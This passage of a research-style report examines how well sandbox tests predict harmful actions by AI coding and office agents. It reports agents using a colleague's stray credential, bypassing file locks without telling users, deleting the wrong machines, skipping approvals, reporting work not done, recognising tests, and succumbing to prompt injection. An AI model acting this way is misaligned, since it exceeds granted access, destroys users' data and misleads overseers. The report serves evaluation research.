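| June 2025 | Users can turn on internet access in the cloud | None |
| August 2025 | Codex works in code editors on users' computers | None |
| September 2025 | Default sandbox on Mac and Linux, which users can approve commands to bypass | None |
| November 2025 | Experimental sandbox for Windows | First test, on preserving users' edits |
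| February 2026 | Default sandbox on Windows too | Test continues |

In September, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) covered GPT-5-Codex, which ran both in the cloud and on users' machines. The addendum mentioned deleted files and databases only as possible results of an attack. In November, OpenAI updated the model and announced "fewer destructive actions such as git reset", so it had evidently seen such actions before. Later that month, about three months after programmers were first able to use Codex in their own editors, OpenAI published its first evaluation of destructive actions.

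The new test addressed a gap, because a programmer's unsaved changes are inside the workspace, where the sandbox protects them least. But OpenAI did not mention credentials when describing the test, so a good score would be weak evidence that an agent wouldn't use a stray token to delete a remote database.

### Tests with too little access, or too much

If a sandbox contains no usable credential, its rate of credential misuse will be zero, even for an agent that would use someone else's if it found one. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions from public projects, cut each one off partway, and had another model play the user and write the results of the agent's commands. The agent had to upload some code, but its own credential failed, and they had planted a colleague's valid credential in a nearby file.

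Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro each continued the same 100 sessions, and each used the colleague's credential in one to six of them. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that "switching accounts might be risky" but switched anyway. These rates could understate how readily agents use a credential they find, because in some runs the agent never ran a command that would have revealed it. The database study had the same problem, because agents rarely saw the planted password.

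A test that makes every unauthorised action possible has the opposite problem. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test whether agents stay within their instructions when nothing forces them to. It built 286 tasks from 44 real cases in which agents had overstepped, and ran four models in three scaffolds. Agents took a forbidden action in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the configuration. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash was supposed to find a sales target or similar figure for the quarter in its workspace, but it searched the user's home directory instead and read a private finance file.

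An agent that couldn't read the home directory could not have done this. If a user's settings blocked three-quarters of the forbidden actions, and agents didn't try to get around the block, the 19.2% rate would fall to about 5%. That still wouldn't be a mishap rate, because more than a third of the violations came from tasks where the forbidden action caused no direct harm.

### When a restriction prompts a workaround

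Agents often look for another route when they are blocked. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with three narrow tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six could do the job, but the researchers made the narrow ones return temporary errors, such as a failed connection. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in only 5 tasks, but switched to one in 13 more after trying one narrow tool and in another 35 after trying two. Without the errors, it might have used powerful tools in about 1% of tasks instead of about 10%. The PocketOS agent also met an obstacle before it turned to a more powerful credential, although its obstacle was a mismatch, not a temporary error.

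Lim and Neo found similar persistence when the file an agent needed to edit was read-only. The models got around the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, often by changing the file's permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra once removed a second lock that it had correctly recognised as deliberate, and never told the user.

The researchers then added a written rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro completely stopped bypassing the lock, but Kimi K3 still did so in 13 sessions. The rule made such a difference because the agent could remove the lock. A sandbox enforced by the operating system should be harder to bypass, so a test with removable locks may overstate the risk to people who use such a sandbox.

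### Has anyone isolated the effect of privilege?

A direct experiment would give the same model the same task in the same scaffold, once with a narrow token within reach and once with a broad one, and compare the damage. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. Lim and Neo changed the instructions and kept the access the same. Yang and colleagues measured which tools agents chose, but not how much less damage the agents would do without the powerful ones.

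*SkillScope* (2026) compared agents' actions before and after restricting their skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and scripts. The skills it restricted had led agents to take actions their tasks didn't require, and the restrictions allowed those actions only when a task called for them. Excessive actions fell by 89%, from 279 to 31, and agents could still complete all 249 tasks, which suggests that tighter limits needn't make agents less useful. But the study counted excessive actions rather than damage, and it used skills already known to cause such actions, so the reduction for an average skill would probably be smaller.

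The database study ran agents with both default and restricted access, and by planting a password, it showed that a restriction can fail when agents can reach a stronger credential. But it varied only agents' official access, not the scope of a token they might find. Evaluators could help fill this gap by running their existing tests under each access mode and publishing the rates separately.

### Could a careless script have done the same?

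Some people see these mishaps as failures of infrastructure. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that Crane blamed Railway more than Cursor, while many commenters thought user error could be equally to blame. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, takes a similar view of the July 2026 deletions. Shumer lost his files because of a wrong path, a decades-old kind of scripting error, and Vaughan notes that none of the reported deletions happened behind Codex's sandbox. He concludes that the defence is "architectural, not behavioural", and that users should set permissions according to how much loss they can tolerate.

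This argument is persuasive for the home directories. A script with the wrong path would have erased the same files, and a workspace limit would have saved most of them whichever model was running. The limit doesn't protect everything, however. Vaughan also describes a user who lost an entire project in April 2026 after an automatic reviewer approved the deletion.

The argument is weaker for PocketOS. An ordinary script would normally have stopped with an error at the credential mismatch, but the agent used a stray token to delete the volume. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes coding agents as turning familiar weaknesses in configuration into "adaptive execution". A token with broad permissions in a forgotten file is one of those weaknesses, and it can do no harm for years until an agent looks for a way past an obstacle.

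A narrower token would have prevented the PocketOS loss, and so would an agent that reported the mismatch to Crane. The choice of model matters even when permissions are the same. Kimi K3 broke the written rule about locked files in 13 sessions, while two other models with the same access never did. A sandbox test can therefore help a customer choose between agents, provided it gives them roughly the access they will have in the customer's systems.

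## Is the agent that was tested the agent people run?

Even if a customer gives an agent the same access it had in a test, the agent may differ from the one tested. The score describes one version of a model with a particular system prompt, scaffold, set of tools and amount of reasoning, on runs of a certain length. Developers and customers can change any of these after the test, often without changing the product's name.

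### Versions of a model

Developers keep updating models after release. In April 2026, OpenAI scored GPT-5.5 at 0.90 for avoiding destructive actions. In July, OpenAI reported 0.88 for the model in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), explaining that comparison scores come from recent snapshots of earlier models and so may differ slightly from those published earlier.

GPT-5.5's failure rate rose from 10% to 12%, but this doesn't show that the model became more destructive. OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs, and distinguishing a two-point gap from chance would take about 1,900 runs of each version. The test or its prompt may also have changed.

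Other scores changed more between the same two cards. GPT-5.5's score for resisting hidden instructions in connected services rose from 0.963 to 1.000, while its score for safe answers about violent wrongdoing fell from 0.979 to 0.940. On both tests, the scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 stayed the same to three decimal places. OpenAI may have reused the older models' figures instead of testing them again. If so, neighbouring columns of the same table show results from tests run in different months.

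One name can also cover two versions at the same time. On 6 August 2026 OpenAI put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT and left the July version in Codex and ChatGPT Work. The card for the update doesn't include the destructive-actions test. A programmer who read the newest card for GPT-5.6 Sol would have read about a model that Codex didn't use.

### Cautionary prompts and reasoning effort

The GPT-5.6 card shows that the prompting about conflicting edits that OpenAI added to Codex for GPT-5.3-Codex was part of a broader practice. In the tests reported in earlier cards, OpenAI gave its models extra prompting meant to stop them overwriting data, and it deployed them with that prompting too. It trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data without the extra prompting, while also making the model more autonomous.

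The earlier scores were therefore for a model with a warning, and applied only to products that included the warning. OpenAI hasn't published scores for the same model with and without the warning, so nobody outside the company can tell how much difference it made.

The prompting also makes the trend harder to interpret. The biggest rise between successive models came with GPT-5.3-Codex, for which OpenAI had described the new prompting, so some of the improvement may come from the prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 0.83, against 0.88 for GPT-5.5. If OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 with its old warning, GPT-5.5 had help that Sol didn't. If OpenAI removed the warning from both, its absence might explain why GPT-5.5's score had fallen from 0.90. OpenAI doesn't specify in the card which it did. Sol's lower score is more useful to other companies in one respect, because it doesn't depend on a prompt that their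 products may lack.

A system prompt can also make an agent less careful. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, and that system prompts emphasising persistence could strengthen this tendency. OpenAI gives no figure for the prompts' effect. Someone who leaves an agent running overnight may tell it not to give up without realising that this could make it more likely to overstep.

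OpenAI suspects that reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does before it acts, also contributes. Its staff often use the highest settings, where Sol is more persistent than GPT-5.5. For the August versions, OpenAI ran its capability tests at the highest settings but its safety tests at the lowest, because most ChatGPT use happens there. Testing safety at the lowest settings makes sense for a chatbot, but the resulting score would be a poor guide to a coding agent working at full effort on a hard problem.

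### The same model in different scaffolds

In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested how much the scaffold (or "harness") matters. They ran four models in three scaffolds on 128 cases, three times each. Each case combines an ordinary task with a malicious instruction in something the agent has to read, such as a setup guide or an email. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, as judged by GPT-5.4.

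| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54% | 37% | 65% |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 13% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81% | 55% | 66% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31% | 27% | 15% |

Moving GLM-5.2 from OpenClaw to Nanobot cut its unsafe-action rate by more than three-quarters. It completed 93% of the ordinary tasks in Nanobot and 95% in OpenClaw, so the drop didn't come from doing less. It also wasn't much better at spotting danger in Nanobot. It had identified a concrete risk in 92% of its OpenClaw runs, but the attack still succeeded in more than half of them.

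A customer couldn't correct for the scaffold with a single conversion factor. Switching from OpenClaw to Nanobot divides GLM-5.2's rate by more than four, but MiniMax M3's by only about 1.2. Switching from OpenClaw to Hermes lowers the rates of three models and raises DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. The safest model is MiniMax M3 in OpenClaw and Hermes, but GLM-5.2 in Nanobot. All of these cases involve attacks, though, and a scaffold that helps a model resist malicious text won't necessarily stop it from deleting the wrong folder by mistake.

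*REDAgentBench*, which also tests attacks, found a smaller effect. One model, Qwen-plus, carried out the harmful action in 69.9% of cases in the Hermes scaffold, 66.6% in OpenClaw and 61.1% in Codex. The Hermes and Codex figures cover 1,661 cases each, but OpenClaw's 1,001 harmful runs equal 66.6% only if it had about 1,500 cases. Codex had 1,014 harmful runs, so whether OpenClaw's rate is higher than Codex's could depend on the missing cases.

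The wording of the instructions made far more difference. *REDAgentBench* replayed cases that had ended in harm, adding either a reminder of the specific rule at stake, a "self-reminder", or neutral text. The specific reminder prevented 368 of 434 harmful runs, a fall of 74 percentage points. These figures imply 496 replays, with the harmful share falling from about 88% to 13%. The self-reminder helped moderately. Neutral text had no meaningful effect, so the improvement didn't come just from adding words.

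The researchers knew which rule each case would test, but a product's designer has to write the system prompt before knowing what will go wrong, so the benefit of stating the relevant rule would probably be smaller in ordinary use. The result also means that a test whose prompt states the relevant rule can make an agent look much safer than it will be in a product whose prompt omits it.

For some of its models, *ClawsBench* separately varied the guides to each office service and a set of ten general rules, five of them about safety. With guides but no rules, unsafe-action rates ranged from 9% to 48%. Adding the rules cut Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rate in Google's scaffold, Gemini CLI, from 48% to 33%. In OpenClaw, the same model's rate was 18% without the rules and 23% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

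The rules may have worked better in Gemini CLI because Li, Choe and colleagues wrote them after studying 1,200 runs of this model in that scaffold. OpenClaw blocks shell commands unless they are on a list of six or have an approved exception. The researchers describe Gemini CLI as "fail-open", meaning that an action can go ahead when a safety check fails, and they attribute its higher rates to this design.

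### Products from other companies

Cursor, which PocketOS was using, and similar products add their own prompts and tools to models that other companies developed and tested. None of the three experiments above included Cursor, but *ClawsBench* included a rough equivalent, OpenClaw, which can run models from several developers. With the guides and rules in place, the Anthropic and OpenAI models had unsafe-action rates in OpenClaw within three percentage points of their rates in their developers' own scaffolds.

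That is mildly reassuring, but similar averages can hide large differences on particular tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never broke the legal block on changing contracts in OpenClaw, but it did so in at least 15% of runs in Claude Code, its developer's own scaffold. The authentication warning that led GPT-5.4 to refuse work in OpenClaw didn't stop it in Codex. A law firm choosing software to manage its contracts would care more about the Claude result than about the average.

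A scaffold's tools also affect what a model can do. Without the guides and rules, GPT-5.4 completed 1% of ordinary tasks in OpenClaw and 30% in Codex, which already includes information for the model about its tools. A model with a low unsafe-action rate in a scaffold with poor tools may therefore have a higher rate in a product with better ones.

Companies that use OpenAI's API can also change when an agent asks for permission, because OpenAI trains its models to follow a confirmation policy in their instructions and lets these companies customise it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 on confirming financial transactions, but a shopping app could tell it to buy anything under $50 without asking. If the model then made a purchase like Fowler's eggs, it would be following its instructions, and OpenAI's score wouldn't apply.

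Independent evaluators often use a generic scaffold instead of a commercial product. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) tested whether three agents would leak data in 12 realistic tasks without attackers. Each institute built its own test system around a ReAct-style scaffold, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. No agent completed every task correctly and safely. Using two separate systems makes it less likely that a quirk in one produced the result, but neither system shows how the same model would behave in Cursor or Claude Code.

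### Long runs and lost instructions

A model's context window limits how much text it can work with at once. When a long run fills the window, many scaffolds replace earlier parts of the conversation with a summary. OpenAI calls this compaction and has used it with its coding models since at least GPT-5.2-Codex. Compaction lets an agent work for much longer, but the summary may leave out a rule the user gave at the start.

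Li, Choe and colleagues cite a documented case in which compression removed an agent's safety instructions and the agent went on to delete hundreds of emails. A test in which the agent handles emails soon after reading the instructions would not reproduce this failure. The agent might obey every time because the instructions would still be in its context. Two products with the same model and instructions could also behave differently late in a run if only one keeps the instructions outside the text it summarises.

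Longer runs also give an agent more chances to make a mistake. In a hypothetical case where each step has an independent 0.1% chance of an unsafe action, a run of 15 steps, the limit in the database study, has about a 1.5% chance of containing one, and a run of 300 steps has about a 26% chance. The real risk probably varies from step to step, but a rate per episode means little without the length of the episodes. OpenAI advises people who use GPT-5.6 as a coding agent to supervise it, particularly over long runs.

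Some agent products now run with no natural end. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and added an appendix on 29 September about dots, always-on agents that use the same model. The scores in the original card predate dots, and one of them could substitute for a test of dots only if it covered very long runs.

### Matching a score to a product

Customers can match a score to a product only if they know which configuration was tested. The table shows how much OpenAI disclosed about GPT-5.5's score of 0.90 for avoiding destructive actions.

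| Detail | What OpenAI disclosed | What a customer may have instead |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The name and release date | A later snapshot |
| System prompt | The existence of extra cautionary prompting, revealed in a later card | No warning, or a prompt that stresses persistence |
| Tools and access | A workspace that contains a user's changes | A live database or a stray token |
| Reasoning effort | Nothing specific to this test | The highest setting |
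| Scaffold | Only that the test ran offline | Cursor or another company's product |
| Length of run | Nothing specific to this score | Hours of work, with summaries |

A developer could fill most of these gaps with a few lines of text. It should also publish the number of runs and how it judged harm. *REDAgentBench* found that reading transcripts instead of checking the final state of the environment understated harm by about 8 to 12 percentage points.

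Testing every configuration would cost too much. Two model versions, four levels of reasoning, five scaffolds and three system prompts already make 120 combinations. Li, Choe and colleagues tested 33 conditions and left some combinations out because the best models are expensive to run.

If the developer releases the test tasks, a company can repeat some of them in its own product. About 20 independent runs of each configuration would usually reveal a gap as large as the one between GLM-5.2's results in OpenClaw and Nanobot, but confirming a rise in the unsafe-action rate from 10% to 13% would take about 1,800 runs of each. A small test after every change of model, prompt or scaffold could therefore catch a large drop in safety, but it would miss most modest ones.

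## Do test environments resemble real work closely enough?

A tester can match a product's model, scaffold and permissions and still put the agent in a workspace unlike any real one. People's computers hold months of files, half-finished edits, links to folders elsewhere, and several items with nearly the same name. An agent at work may also be hours into a conversation and have access to other people's data, and its mistakes affect real people.

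Details missing from a sandbox can cause real losses. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes a case in which a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines. The model couldn't find their names where it looked, so it picked three other machines without asking, killed the processes running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that this might have destroyed uncommitted work. This mishap could not have happened in a sandbox with only three clearly labelled machines and nobody's work on them.

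In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) found that 23 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm in their catalogue involved a wrong target, such as the wrong path, environment or recipient. No other cause was more frequent.

Public test environments contain some of this clutter. Hu and colleagues give SABER's workspaces source code, configuration files and a git history, but they generated 261 of the 716 tasks from templates, and every run starts from a fresh workspace. Li, Lin and colleagues also load a fresh snapshot for each run of *BeSafe-Bench*, so that one task can't interfere with another. Starting fresh is good experimental practice, but it removes the leftovers of earlier work. *V³AST-Bench* criticises existing tests of coding agents for minimal working directories and shallow workflows.

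### A mishap that depended on empty files

A bug report about Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, shows how much can depend on one unusual detail. iCloud, Apple's online storage service, can free up space on a Mac by removing a file's contents and leaving a placeholder. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2023) explains that the Mac's file browser still displays the file, with an icon showing that it needs downloading. While reorganising a user's documents, Cowork copied empty placeholders and then deleted the originals.

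If the Mac had held the complete files, the same two commands would have moved them safely. Checking the copies might not have helped. A common method compares checksums, short codes computed from each file's contents, but a copy of an empty file has the same checksum as the original.

Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt this situation and nine other destructive incidents, then ran them in two commercial products with approval prompts switched off. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 each destroyed the placeholder files in all three runs. Neither lost anything in control runs without the hazard. Neither did any harm in its 27 runs of the other nine incidents, so a test without the placeholders would have given both an unsafe-action rate of 0% instead of 10%. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did not make the mistake. Claude Code's deletion of 48,000 files depended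 on a similar oddity, folders that were really links.

Earlier conversation is harder to reconstruct than files. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev describes how an agent's command wiped the infrastructure behind his course platform, DataTalks.Club. The agent was using Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure and keeps a state file listing what it manages. Gruntwork, an infrastructure company, points out that Grigorev had moved to a new computer and the state file was still on the old one.

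When Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt this incident with an old state file, neither product destroyed anything in three runs. No model reproduced a second version of it either. The researchers attribute most such failures to reproduce an incident to missing context, because reports include the harmful command but little of the conversation and tool outputs that led to it.

### Evaluation awareness

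A model may also recognize that an artificial environment is a test, which is called evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each complete record and classified it as a test or real use. One monitor searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested, and another searched for reasoning about how it would be graded or overseen, which OpenAI calls metagaming.

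| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector classifies the record as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Model reasons about grading or oversight | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The detector relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. When it misclassified a real conversation as a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. On all three measures, the figures for conversations replayed from real use were within a factor of 2.6 of the real figures.

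The real conversations came from ChatGPT and excluded Codex, while several of the tests were coding tasks for agents, so some of the gap may reflect the difference between chatting and coding. That difference can't explain the whole gap, because the detector also recognised almost all of the question-and-answer tests.

Asking a model directly whether a record comes from a test probably overstates how often it would suspect this unprompted. Searching its written reasoning for mentions of a test understates its awareness, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models and found that they could separate test prompts from real ones, although a model that represents this difference doesn't necessarily act on it.

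### Newer models

In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues asked 12 models to sort 413 test records from 333 records of real use, including 145 real agent sessions. They scored each model by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model did best within each of the three commercial families.

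These scores depend on how researchers word the question. GPT-5.4 labeled at most 5% of records from a coding benchmark as tests when asked about the motive behind the task, but more than 89% when asked about the records' origin. The scores also depend on which real records researchers choose. In one comparison, every model rated sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Small differences between models' scores may therefore come from how researchers measured them.

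OpenAI's newer models still show signs of test awareness. OpenAI found slightly more metagaming in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort, particularly on impossible coding tasks, but almost no metagaming in replayed conversations. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, found no evidence of test awareness in Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning, but it had access only to summaries, which could leave out a passing suspicion.

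Some of a model's suspicion that it is being tested would also arise in real work. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, separates clues in the task from clues in the environment. If real users set similar tasks, a task that looks like an exercise will make the model suspicious in real use too, so the test is still representative. An artificial file system or an implausible date makes the test less representative because real users' computers don't have them. To tell the two kinds of clue apart, the institute compared its tests with its own staff's real Claude Code sessions.

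### Which way does suspicion bias a test?

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual in order to pass, in which case the test understates its unsafe-action rate in real use. It may instead take more risks because it believes nothing is real, and then the test overstates the rate. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues mention both possibilities, and OpenAI warns that careless behaviour may come from models "mistakenly believing they are only in a toy environment".

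An agent that becomes careless when it thinks it is being tested would also be dangerous outside tests, because it could mistake real work for a test. The GPT-5.2 detector made that mistake with about one real conversation in 19. If such an agent did the same, a student whose request looked like an exercise could lose real files.

*SayDo* offers some evidence that models act more safely when they suspect they are being tested. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion, compared with 39% of its other episodes, and the other two open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when suspicious. This correlation doesn't show that suspicion makes models safer, because an obvious hazard might make a model both more suspicious and more careful. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that the correct behaviour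 might be to refuse, but it poured the liquid anyway.

Even if suspicion caused the whole difference, it might not change the overall rate much. If one episode in five showed suspicion, the combined rate would be 0.2 × 24% + 0.8 × 39% = 36%, only three points below the rate without suspicion. Unstated suspicion could make the true bias larger.

### Experiments that change realism

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tested the effect of making a simulated environment more convincing. In their audits, one model invents a scenario and simulates the results of the tested model's actions. They had the tested model criticise each simulated step, revised the step, and kept the version the tested model found most realistic. Then they showed it one audit and one real conversation and asked which was more realistic.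 If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the audit half the time.

| Model | Standard audit chosen | Improved audit chosen | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

The last column comes from judge models' scores for misbehaviour in general, which covers much more than destructive actions. Three models scored worse in the realistic audits than in the standard ones and GPT-5.5 scored better, but the scenarios also differed. In the standard audits, GPT-5.5 often took drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator about wrongdoing, and the realistic audits no longer created the situations that prompted this. Claude Opus 4.8 skipped approval steps or reported work it hadn't done more often in the realistic audits, partly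 because longer workflows gave it more opportunities. The experiment therefore shows that realism changes what a test finds, but not how much of the change comes from models' beliefs about whether they are being tested.

A small comparison by Wang, Alam and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of a clue that the agent is being tested. Four of their rebuilt incidents included a sentence about scoring or a deadline that the original reports lacked. Agents caused harm in 27 of 59 runs with the sentence (46%) and 27 of 57 without it (47%). So few runs can't rule out a true difference of up to about 18 percentage points in either direction, and a deadline isn't really a sign of a test.

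Recognising the incident itself didn't seem to help models avoid the harm either. When three models saw the opening of each rebuild, they named the right incident for only 12 of 108. The harm recurred in at least seven of those 12 and in about half of the rest.

Other researchers have directly altered models' awareness of being tested by changing the models' internal activity. This shifted safety-relevant behaviour, according to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, so awareness can affect what a model does. How much it affects the rate of accidental deletions is still unknown.

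### Experiments that change the stakes

Stated consequences can have a large effect. Wang, Alam and colleagues took the rebuilt incidents in which each model had most reliably caused harm, and added a note after every tool output:

| Note | Share of runs with harm |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98%, depending on the model |
| Neutral text of the same length | 83–98% |
| The hazard only | 58–82% |
| The hazard and its consequence | 2.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at most 62% for the others |

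Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 58% of runs when the note stated only the fact, but in 1 of 40 runs when the note also stated the consequence, for example that running the tests would delete the production database. An agent convinced that the workspace was fake would have had little reason to act differently after the warning. But a suspicious model might also have guessed from the warning what was being tested, so the result doesn't prove that Claude believed the data was real.

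*AURA-Eval* (2026) changed one feature of a scenario at a time. Agents that had acted safely in the original acted unsafely in 45 of 86 cases (52%) when the designers removed human oversight, and in 14 of 78 (18%) when they increased the scale. In one scenario, models didn't send customers' personal data outside the company in the original, but did when the user had approved sharing in advance and become unavailable. That change also gave the agent more authority, so the lack of oversight may not fully explain the result. A test with a simulated user who always answers could miss this failure.

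For many accidents, it may hardly matter whether the agent thinks it is being tested. Wang, Alam and colleagues examined 164 harmful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, the agent had already read something that showed the hazard, such as a list of empty placeholders, but never named the hazard before acting. An agent that doesn't notice a risk can't decide to take it because the environment seems fake. DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried on despite a clear last-minute warning in 22 of its 49 harmful runs. Disbelief that the environment was real is a more plausible explanation there, though the model may just have ignored the warning.

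### Attempts to build realistic environments

Some researchers fix details that give a simulation away. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) tested agents that run the life support of a simulated habitat. Early agents noticed that two readings had the same timestamp, and one recognised the simulator from its sensor names. The researchers then used realistic dates, made each tool call take a little time and renamed the equipment. In the 672 episodes they analysed afterwards, no agent wrote in its reports that it was in a simulation, although some may have suspected it.

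Other researchers add the software that surrounds an agent in real use. Ahlqvist and colleagues ran models in the scaffolds of Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, with their normal prompts and tool descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rated coding audits as more realistic than real conversations 21% of the time, up from 9%. For GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figure reached only about 3%, so they still identified the test almost every time.

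Real repositories contain history that would be hard to invent. Lim and Neo continued real coding sessions from public projects. Williams and colleagues gave their tool simulator the code as it stood at the time of each conversation, including files not yet committed.

Wang, Alam and colleagues instead started from 253 reports of mishaps and built 108 offline replications of 96 incidents. They gave 106 of the replications at least one control intended to remove the suspected cause. In replications of incidents with no attacker, the five models they tested caused harm in 20% to 31% of runs, compared with at most 1% in the controls. The details of the environment mattered far more than the choice among these five models. Across all 108 replications, differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explained 2%.

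At least one of the five models repeated the harm in 57 rebuilds, or 53%. The published success rate of 89% also counts 39 rebuilds that succeeded later, with older or weaker models, more turns, or product details that the reports had omitted. A different model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions, and only six of its rebuilds matched the first ones on whether the harm recurred. Public reports evidently leave out enough detail that two builders can produce quite different tests.

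### The cost to control and repeatability

Making a test more realistic can also change what it tests. In the experiment by Ahlqvist and colleagues, the audits drifted from their intended subject as the models revised them. GPT-5.5 was the worst critic, with feedback that took the test's purpose into account only about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 4.8. A designer who wants to know whether an agent will delete a shared folder may end up with a realistic workday in which the agent never faces that choice.

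Ahlqvist and colleagues also used a similar amount of computing to run longer audits with several branches. The worst branches contained more concerning behaviour than the realistic audits, but were less realistic. A researcher might reasonably prefer them for finding possible failures, but not for estimating how an agent normally behaves.

Tests are easier to repeat when they involve only files. With the owner's consent, a tester could copy a cluttered workspace, remove private information and restore the same copy before every run. This would preserve the odd links and unfinished edits, and researchers could change one of them at a time. Remote services and other people are much harder to keep the same between runs, and an unreleased agent with access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

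Testers need many different workspaces as well as many runs, because repeated runs in one frozen workspace test only the conditions present there. For example, a thousand runs on a Mac without iCloud placeholders would reveal nothing about the Cowork failure.

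## How much harm do human approvals stop?

Most of the sandboxes described so far run the agent alone, but many products ask a person to approve risky steps. These approvals affect the chance that somebody stops an unsafe act, and few sandbox tests measure that chance.

When a coding agent proposes a command, the scaffold checks it against a set of rules. If the rules don't allow the command, the scaffold pauses the agent and shows the command to the user. OpenAI says Codex users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. If the user refuses, the agent has to find another way or stop. Browser agents often rely more on the model to decide when to ask for approval.

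Human approval prevents harm only if the agent or product requests it before the harmful step and the person notices that the step is harmful.

### Does the agent ask?

OpenAI tests whether its models ask for confirmation when they use a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes communication and 0.93 for general confirmations. GPT-5.5 scored 1.00, 0.98 and 0.94. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases, so the small differences between the two models may be due to chance. Both models' scores look better than Operator's 92% in January 2025, except perhaps for general confirmations, but the tests may not be comparable.

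If 0.98 means that Sol asked in 98% of the cases where it should have, a person who had it buy something every week could expect about one unconfirmed purchase a year. Over a million purchases, 20,000 would be unconfirmed, but most of these would do no harm because the user wanted the item anyway. If 1% of the purchases Sol was about to make were wrong, and it was equally likely to ask about right and wrong ones, a million purchases would include 10,000 wrong ones. Sol would make 200 of these without asking. It would ask about the other 9,800, and whether they were stopped would depend on the user noticing the mistake.

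The 200 could be an underestimate. A model that has misunderstood its instructions may also wrongly treat an action as already approved, so it may be least likely to request approval when human review matters most. Operator's purchase of Fowler's eggs may be an example.

### Does the person notice?

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. These rates don't show how many dangerous commands people catch, because most commands are safe and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex, described below, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Both Anthropic articles still treat the high rate as a sign that people click without reading.

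Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a special environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

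The testers may have been less careful than people at work because none of their own files were at risk, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also benefits commercially from showing that people review badly, because it sells a product that can work longer without them. Still, even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would miss more than half.

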